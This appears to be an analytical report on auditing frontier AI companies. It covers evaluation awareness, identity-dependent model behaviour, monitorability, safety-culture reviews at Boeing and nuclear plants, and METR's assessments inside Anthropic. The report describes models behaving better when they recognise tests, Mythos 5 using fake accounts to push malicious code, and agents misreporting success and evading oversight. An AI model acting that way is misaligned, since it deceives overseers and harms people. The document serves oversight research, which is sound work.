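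### When the model recognises the test

The main problem with behavioural monitoring is evaluation awareness, which more runs would not solve. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 30,000 clean runs show only how it behaves in tests.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it acted on the possibility, but an auditor could hardly assume that it took the test for ordinary work.

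*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audits. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether recognition of the test had shaped a definite choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how the choices changed, or whether they got better or worse. An auditor would need that estimate to correct a score.

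There is some direct evidence that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when one extra line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. If the effect is real and Fable 5.2 recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, then its 4.1% underestimates how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

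Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two studies. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a contest. An auditor therefore can't simply add a safety margin to every score, because a score could be too high or too low.

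A model's belief that a situation is artificial does not excuse harm, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

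Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation. A certificate that recorded only the improved score would leave out that disagreement.

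### The same questions from different people

A model can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published an experiment on this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*. They used 280 identities, some real and some invented, in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put the user's name, email address and job into the background information that Claude Code gives the model, and kept the questions the same.

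In four tasks, Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each identity got about 100 questions per task, and Zhong and colleagues compared the results with the average for ordinary Americans.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities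 but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had intended this treatment and think it is almost certainly an accident of training.

They then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16.

How often the models mentioned the user's identity changed over time. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of its reasoning records, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models in the study mentioned it in less than 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The answers from those Claude and GPT models still shifted, so an auditor who searched their reasoning records for signs of recognition would find almost none and might wrongly conclude that the identity had made no difference.

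The study measured answers to fixed questions, not conduct in long or dangerous tasks. In a small pilot, the user's identity also had no detectable effect on how a model judged whether other agents had cheated. These results do not show that safety researchers get a completely different Claude. But an auditor's name or employer can also indicate to the model who the user is, as when an embedded evaluator has a company email address. Unknown people at AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as famous ones. When Zhong and colleagues described invented Anthropic employees as testers of misaligned behaviour, Claude reasoned about being evaluated in up to 48% of its responses to some of them.

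An auditor can at least measure this effect by running part of each test under ordinary invented names and comparing the results.

### Whether to sample real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people review random samples of real interactions. He said, "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

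Chiodo's case is strong where a model is already in use. *Claude knows when you're testing it* (jeibros), a newsletter post, describes Anthropic research that looked in Claude's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. These signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations but in 16% to 26% of safety evaluations. Real use also provides the large number of tasks needed to observe rare failures. A popular agent quickly completes 1,200 tasks without the auditor having to invent them.

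*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from Steinhardt's own organisation, Transluce, examined 8,600 real programming sessions. About 2% contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to avoid oversight. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert. A test designer might have thought of this failure, but would have had to guess how common it was.

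Real sessions are harder to judge, though, because nobody has planted a known opportunity to cheat. Suppose agents cheat in 80 of 10,000 sessions, and a reviewer catches all 80 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That adds about 99 false flags, so more than half of the flagged sessions involved no cheating. Auditors would have to check each flagged session, which would require access to customers' private work.

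Steinhardt's objection is strongest before a release, when there is no public use to sample. Even after a release, a random sample is unlikely to reveal a very rare disaster before it happens. An auditor should not wait for a real case of an agent helping with a biological weapon.

A better plan is to use real conversations to design the tests. For an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in mental health crises, Transluce got anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, and used it to make its simulated users more realistic. It then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let it study how their consumer apps differ from the APIs that most evaluators test. This approach still lets Steinhardt test situations before they occur, and it reduces the artificiality that worries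 Chiodo. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and the next model may still recognise the more realistic tests.

### Why monitoring may get harder

Auditors and companies can also watch an agent directly while it works. Usually, another model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and raises an alarm or stops the agent if something looks wrong. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, output and other evidence.

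AISI warned in May 2026 that the properties this oversight depends on were likely to weaken unless developers acted. It then tracked those properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The other studies suggest part of the reason. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the agent's behaviour, and Zhong and colleagues found that newer models seldom mention an influence that still changes their answers. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions could be harder to monitor. Records of actions are more reliable evidence. A log records that an agent deleted a shared file whether or not its reasoning mentioned the other team, although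 someone still has to work out that the deletion was wrong.

A living audit therefore needs to test its monitor regularly. A certificate may depend on a monitor that worked well for last year's model but misses more of a new model's misbehaviour. Auditors could mix known examples of misbehaviour into the records the monitor reads and count how many it flags. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 60 planted examples could still be missing 5% of similar cases. The test doesn't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of misbehaviour that nobody planted.

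## What reviews of safety culture found at Boeing and in nuclear power

Other industries have long used organisational assessment, the slow half of a living audit. Nuclear regulators have supported methods for it since at least 1991, and a 2024 review of Boeing used similar methods.

### How assessors study a safety culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains what it looks for in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of 2011. The emphasis is on putting safety ahead of competing goals, such as cost or schedule. The statement lists nine traits:

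- Leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do.
- People find, assess and correct problems promptly.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- Managers plan and control work so that it stays safe.
- The organisation looks for chances to learn.
- Staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Communication keeps the focus on safety.
- People trust and respect each other.
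- Staff have a questioning attitude, so they avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions.

An NRC guide from April 2025 tells inspectors how to look for these traits at a plant with performance problems.

| Method | What the guide recommends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, alone or in groups | About 20% of staff and supervisors in the teams closest to the problem, 10% in other teams, and every team's head | Slow, and the results depend on the interviewer's skill; a few people can dominate a group |
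| Observation | At least 25 activities in a week if this is the main evidence for a trait | People may act differently or avoid sensitive subjects |
| Documents | Minutes, budgets, bonus rules, performance reviews and problem reports | Written policy may differ from normal practice |
| Study of one event | Tracing a decision or mistake through records and interviews | The result may not apply to other events |
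| Survey | A check of the plant's own survey; the inspectors don't run one | Poor at exploring complicated questions |

At least two inspectors must study each trait independently, using at least two methods. They choose interviewees at random, question any substitutes the plant sends, and ask any supervisors in a group of ordinary workers to leave. They also check whether surveys were anonymous, whether enough people answered and whether the questions were leading.

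Much of a safety culture review involves comparing what people say with what they do. Inspectors can count how often managers mention deadlines in meetings and how often they mention safety. They can read performance reviews to see whether anyone got credit for a safety decision. They also compare accounts from people at different ranks. If managers say that anyone can stop a job, but the maintenance crew can't remember anybody doing so, inspectors will ask what happened the last time someone tried.

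Nuclear operators can also ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for an outside review. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, a team of at least two experts visits for two to three weeks on average and usually returns 18 to 24 months later to check progress.

### The expert panel at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of companies that do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries, so they have much the same conflict of interest as an AI company's safety team.

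The panel of government and industry experts began work in March 2023. Its report appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two trade unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a board member. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

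Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel reviewing Boeing saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that employees who checked the company's planes questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that the written procedures followed US and international frameworks. An assessor who read only the policies would have missed most of the following problems. Many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The documents were complicated and kept changing, and the only explanation for one revision of the main manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Some engineers had new supervisors on the organisation chart but still reported to the old ones.

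The interviews also revealed problems with how employees reported concerns. Boeing had opened an internal reporting site called Speak Up in 2019, but staff did not trust its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not consistently enter these reports into the safety system, so the panel could not verify that anyone had dealt with them. The manager who investigated a report could sometimes be the person who decided the reporter's pay. The panel agreed that Boeing's reorganisation of the staff who worked on the FAA's behalf had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish people through salaries and furlough rankings.

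Product safety determined only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022. Staff at the FAA, which regulates Boeing, described cases in which their managers had made agreements with the company that overruled the FAA's oversight team without consulting it.

The panel's methods had limits. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The briefings may have been routine legal advice, but they could also have made people more guarded. Under confidentiality agreements, the panel could not use assistants or include Boeing's proprietary information in the report. The panel also wrote that "many" or "a majority" of employees lacked certain knowledge but did not give the numbers, so readers can't check how widespread each problem was. Cotra's objection to audits that publish only their conclusions applies here, although this panel explained its reasons at length.

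### The door plug and direct inspection

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024) notes that an FAA panel was already reviewing Boeing at the time. The panel had been at work for ten months and published its report seven weeks after the blowout.

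The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers had opened the plug in the factory for a repair, and nobody had recorded its removal. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the process for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA for failing to ensure that Boeing corrected repeated problems with that process.

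Members of the panel told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had no mandate to investigate particular incidents, though it did consider serious problems that became public during its work. Even with such a mandate, it could not have found four missing bolts by asking people about safety culture. It did find some of the conditions in which such a mistake could go unnoticed, including confusing procedures and staff who were reluctant to report problems. But it found these conditions across the whole company, so an airline could not have used the report to decide which aircraft to check.

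After the accident, the FAA decided that auditing Boeing's paperwork was not enough and also put more of its own inspectors in the factories to watch the work directly. An inspector on the production line might see a missing bolt or record but may never hear that an engineer lost a good assignment after raising a concern, so reviews like the panel's were still needed.

By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 recommendations and was tracking the completion of each, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. In late September 2025 it trusted Boeing enough to let the company again issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power the FAA had taken away. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

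These are signs of progress, but completed recommendations don't show whether employees are less afraid, and finding out would take another round of interviews. The FAA panel recommended regular culture surveys and outside assessments, and said that Boeing's changes needed continued review because organisations naturally drift. It also noted that Boeing had no measurements of whether its earlier reforms of the certification staff had worked.

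### Whether culture scores predict safety

The best evidence comes from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which used a survey from the summer of 2010 covering 63 US nuclear sites, or 97% of those in operation. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The final analysis used 60 statements, and the average score was 5.61.

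Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows eight of them. A negative correlation means that sites with better culture scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
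| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so culture scores seem to carry some information about safety. It is less clear how useful they would be for judging a single plant. The correlation of −0.27 means culture scores account for about 7% of the variation in the next year's shutdowns. If both measures followed bell curves, a site in the lower half for culture would have about a 59% chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns,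 compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to shutdowns. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly −0.5.

Individual correlations were also unstable. Staff ratings of training had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, but only −0.09 a year later. An operator that spent heavily on training because of the first figure might have seen little reduction in shutdowns.

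None of this shows that a better culture causes fewer failures. Good managers or newer equipment could improve both culture and performance. Frequent breakdowns and the inspections that follow could also make staff rate their plant's culture lower. Using performance from the following year doesn't solve this, because a plant with old equipment is likely to have trouble in both years, and the study did not adjust for earlier performance. Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that testing for a causal link would require repeated surveys over several years.

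Earlier research in other industries gave similar results. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews of many studies, in which the correlation between culture and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. The correlation with employees' own reports of their safety behaviour was higher, between 0.43 and 0.61, perhaps partly because people give consistent answers about themselves. An earlier NRC review noted that such evidence was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones, and that the field still needed reliable indicators.

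In the survey, statements about personal responsibility for safety scored an average of 6.54 out of 7 and were related to few of the performance measures. Nearly everyone agrees that safety is their own responsibility, so assessors learn little by asking about it. Statements about a questioning attitude were more informative, because sites with low scores on them had more safety allegations in both years.

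A site's average score can also hide wide differences between its staff. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers. The rest was between people at the same site, so an assessor who interviewed five people could easily mistake their personal views for the culture of the plant. There is also no agreed score at which a culture becomes unhealthy, so a culture score would make a poor pass mark for a certificate.

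### Good ratings at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes, and the boric acid in it had eaten through the six-inch carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

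GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the NRC missed this. The corrosion went undetected for at least four years, during which the NRC consistently rated the operator, FirstEnergy, a "good performer". After the NRC introduced colour-coded ratings in April 2000, the plant received only green ratings, the best possible.

Those were performance ratings based on inspections and operator-reported data, such as unplanned power changes and leaks, so they were closer to monitoring than to a culture review. The data contained warnings. After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up from about 0.06 a few years earlier. The NRC did not pursue the increase because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. An alarm that compared the leak with its own past level would have gone off, but the fixed limit was not reached even when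 leakage was four times that level. The invented certificate with its limit of 20 usable answers has the same weakness, because the chatbot's rate could more than double without triggering a review.

Other signs did not fit any indicator. Staff seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. FirstEnergy responded by making cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance.

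The NRC also had two inspectors based permanently at the plant. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them a report with photographs of rust and boric acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have thought it significant at the time. He lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret it, and the information did not reach people who had that knowledge. The good rating also led the NRC to inspect the plant less often and ask fewer questions. A living audit that reduced its checks on companies with good results could fail in the same way.

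A culture review in 2000 might have picked up that staff had come to accept constant cleaning as normal, if the assessors had asked the maintenance crew what had changed in their work, but it would not have measured the hole. Nobody can know whether it would have led to an earlier shutdown, because the independent review of the plant's culture took place only after the hole was found. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) describes a survey, 88 interviews and observations of work in February 2003. The consultants found that management had not communicated its safety goals consistently and that the plant did not learn systematically from its mistakes. They already knew about the corrosion, which made a weak culture much easier to recognise.

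The shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The plant restarted in March 2004, but the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had fixed the organisational problems.

GAO wanted the NRC to develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC objected that this would draw it into managing the plants. But it changed its approach within a few years, and its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes the steps it took to help inspectors detect weaknesses in culture during their regular work.

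### Which methods would work at an AI company

Most of the basic methods need little adaptation. Assessors could interview a random sample of staff, sit in on release meetings and read the messages in which people argued about a launch. They could also study single events, such as OpenAI's decision to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, and trace the testers' unease from their first comments to the managers who overrode it.

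Such a review could find pressure on staff, ignored warnings and release rules that people don't follow. It would be no better at finding technical faults than the Boeing panel was at finding missing bolts. Its findings would also become less reliable between visits, and people could rehearse their answers. Assessors can make rehearsal harder by asking for specific examples, checking them against records and choosing interviewees at random. An assessor working under a contract would have to negotiate the right to do this.

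The questions would need more work, because a nuclear worker knows roughly what "nuclear safety" means, whereas people at an AI company may use "safety" for offensive answers, misuse by criminals or loss of control over a model. Two teams could agree that safety comes first and mean different things. Asking about particular events would be better, such as whether anyone in the past six months had shortened a test to meet a launch date.

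Anonymity is harder to protect in small teams. If a safety team has 12 members and half of them answer a survey, a manager may be able to guess who wrote what. The NRC guide suggests combining small teams or interviewing people individually. Employees also learn from what happens to their colleagues. For example, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, an assessor would want to know whether others had become less willing to disagree openly, and would need to give them a private way to answer.

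Review results go out of date faster when a company is growing. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees weren't there for a review held a year earlier. The IAEA's usual gap of 18 to 24 months would be far too long for such a company. The half-yearly reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose would fit better, with extra interviews after a reorganisation or the departure of a senior safety manager.

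The nuclear industry's performance data would be the hardest thing to copy. Morrow and colleagues could compare 63 sites that reported the same kinds of data, but there are far fewer frontier AI developers. With eight developers, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and Morrow and colleagues found much weaker correlations for their overall culture score. It is also unclear what to count. A company that withdraws many faulty updates may be careless about releasing them or unusually good at noticing faults.

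For now, an assessor of an AI company would do better to report specific findings than to score its culture. The company can dispute a finding such as "Managers approved two of the last five releases before testing had finished", and the next reviewers can check it. A score of 5.6 out of 7 would mean very little without other companies' results to compare it with. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no such review at a frontier AI company, so it may be most useful to compare an early review with a second one of the same company.

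## METR's assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, the non-profit where Ajeya Cotra works, has come closer than any other outside body to assessing frontier AI companies as organisations. In October 2025 it was reading Anthropic's documents, and a year later it had six people in the company's offices. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free use of their models. In most of its assessments, METR checked whether a company had accurately described the risks from its own models, and none of them was a review of safety culture.

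### Checking a company's argument

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its argument relied on three general claims about Opus 4, which were that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

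METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private evidence METR used. METR read the full report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's judgement would depend on. It then asked staff further questions in writing and in calls, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

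METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on harmful inclinations without stating them in its written reasoning, so Anthropic's tests might not reveal them. METR raised six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review. In the published version, it raised three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Much of the review's benefit therefore doesn't show in the final documents.

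Anthropic chose what to remove from the public version of its report, but it asked METR to comment publicly on those choices. METR found that the redactions were small and all marked, and that they reasonably balanced commercial secrecy with openness. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

This kind of review can expose gaps in an argument, but the company writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence. Anthropic gave similar access for a review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

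### A correct conclusion with weak evidence

METR's next review was less favourable to Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic privately supplied the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research.

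In May 2026 METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, its questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at the kind of judgement the survey asked for. METR added that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, which Anthropic's argument had missed.

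METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

Testing the model would never have revealed the miscounted survey answer, and reviewing the survey alone would have left the size of the risk unclear. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. If METR had not published the original, Anthropic could have corrected its report and left little sign of the first mistake.

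### From one company's report to four companies

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies, rather than single models, at regular intervals and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues made a similar case for studying the whole company.

The pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR studied the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running without the company's permission or control. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode about the report, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), discusses the agents' possible motives, means and opportunities. One possible motive is gaining computing power, and one opportunity arises when agents act without asking a person to approve each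 step.

METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, none of the four companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The report came out in May, about two months after the assessment period ended, so the companies might already have replaced the agents it described. Covering four companies at once does make it harder for any one of them to choose a convenient date.

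METR also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March 2026 and found several weaknesses that had been unknown until then.

### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to check whether they were doing so. Krywko reports that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too.

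Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. By then Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could read this material and publish their reasoning about the risks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

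Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests done inside a company are hard to repeat because outsiders can't rerun them on a system they can't reach.

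### Measuring how fast Anthropic was improving

METR's most detailed assessment had started two months before that announcement. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. A model that speeds up the development of its successor could shorten the time available to find and fix safety problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The data included scores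 for unreleased models, but METR did not request or receive permission to use those models.

Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most of its staff. Those dates are valuable because an auditor who responded only to public releases would start too late. An unreleased model can help build the next one for months while outsiders still think the previous generation is the latest.

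METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR calculated acceleration as the index's rate of increase after October 2025 divided by its rate before. For example, if the rate had gone from 10 points a year to 19, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
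|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The result also depends on which models METR included and how it assumed task difficulty varied. Most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before October 2025 could exaggerate the acceleration. In the example above, if the normal earlier rate had been 12 points a year, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

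METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. The index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The team did not fully agree on the overall estimate, but most members thought that, on well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It is less clear how much faster the models were improving at open-ended work.

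### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

The interviews helped explain what the benchmark scores measured. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR considered this very loose evidence.

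Even if the staff were right that their work was 12 times faster, the company might not be improving its models 12 times faster. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for long training runs, unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so it is only twice as fast.

METR worried that the acceleration might become self-reinforcing. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs that this might change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back.

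### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic had addressed the same subject in its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet doubling its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products.

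Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

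METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's figure and METR's November estimate are not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The real effect was probably larger, because AI had already helped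 a little in the earlier period.

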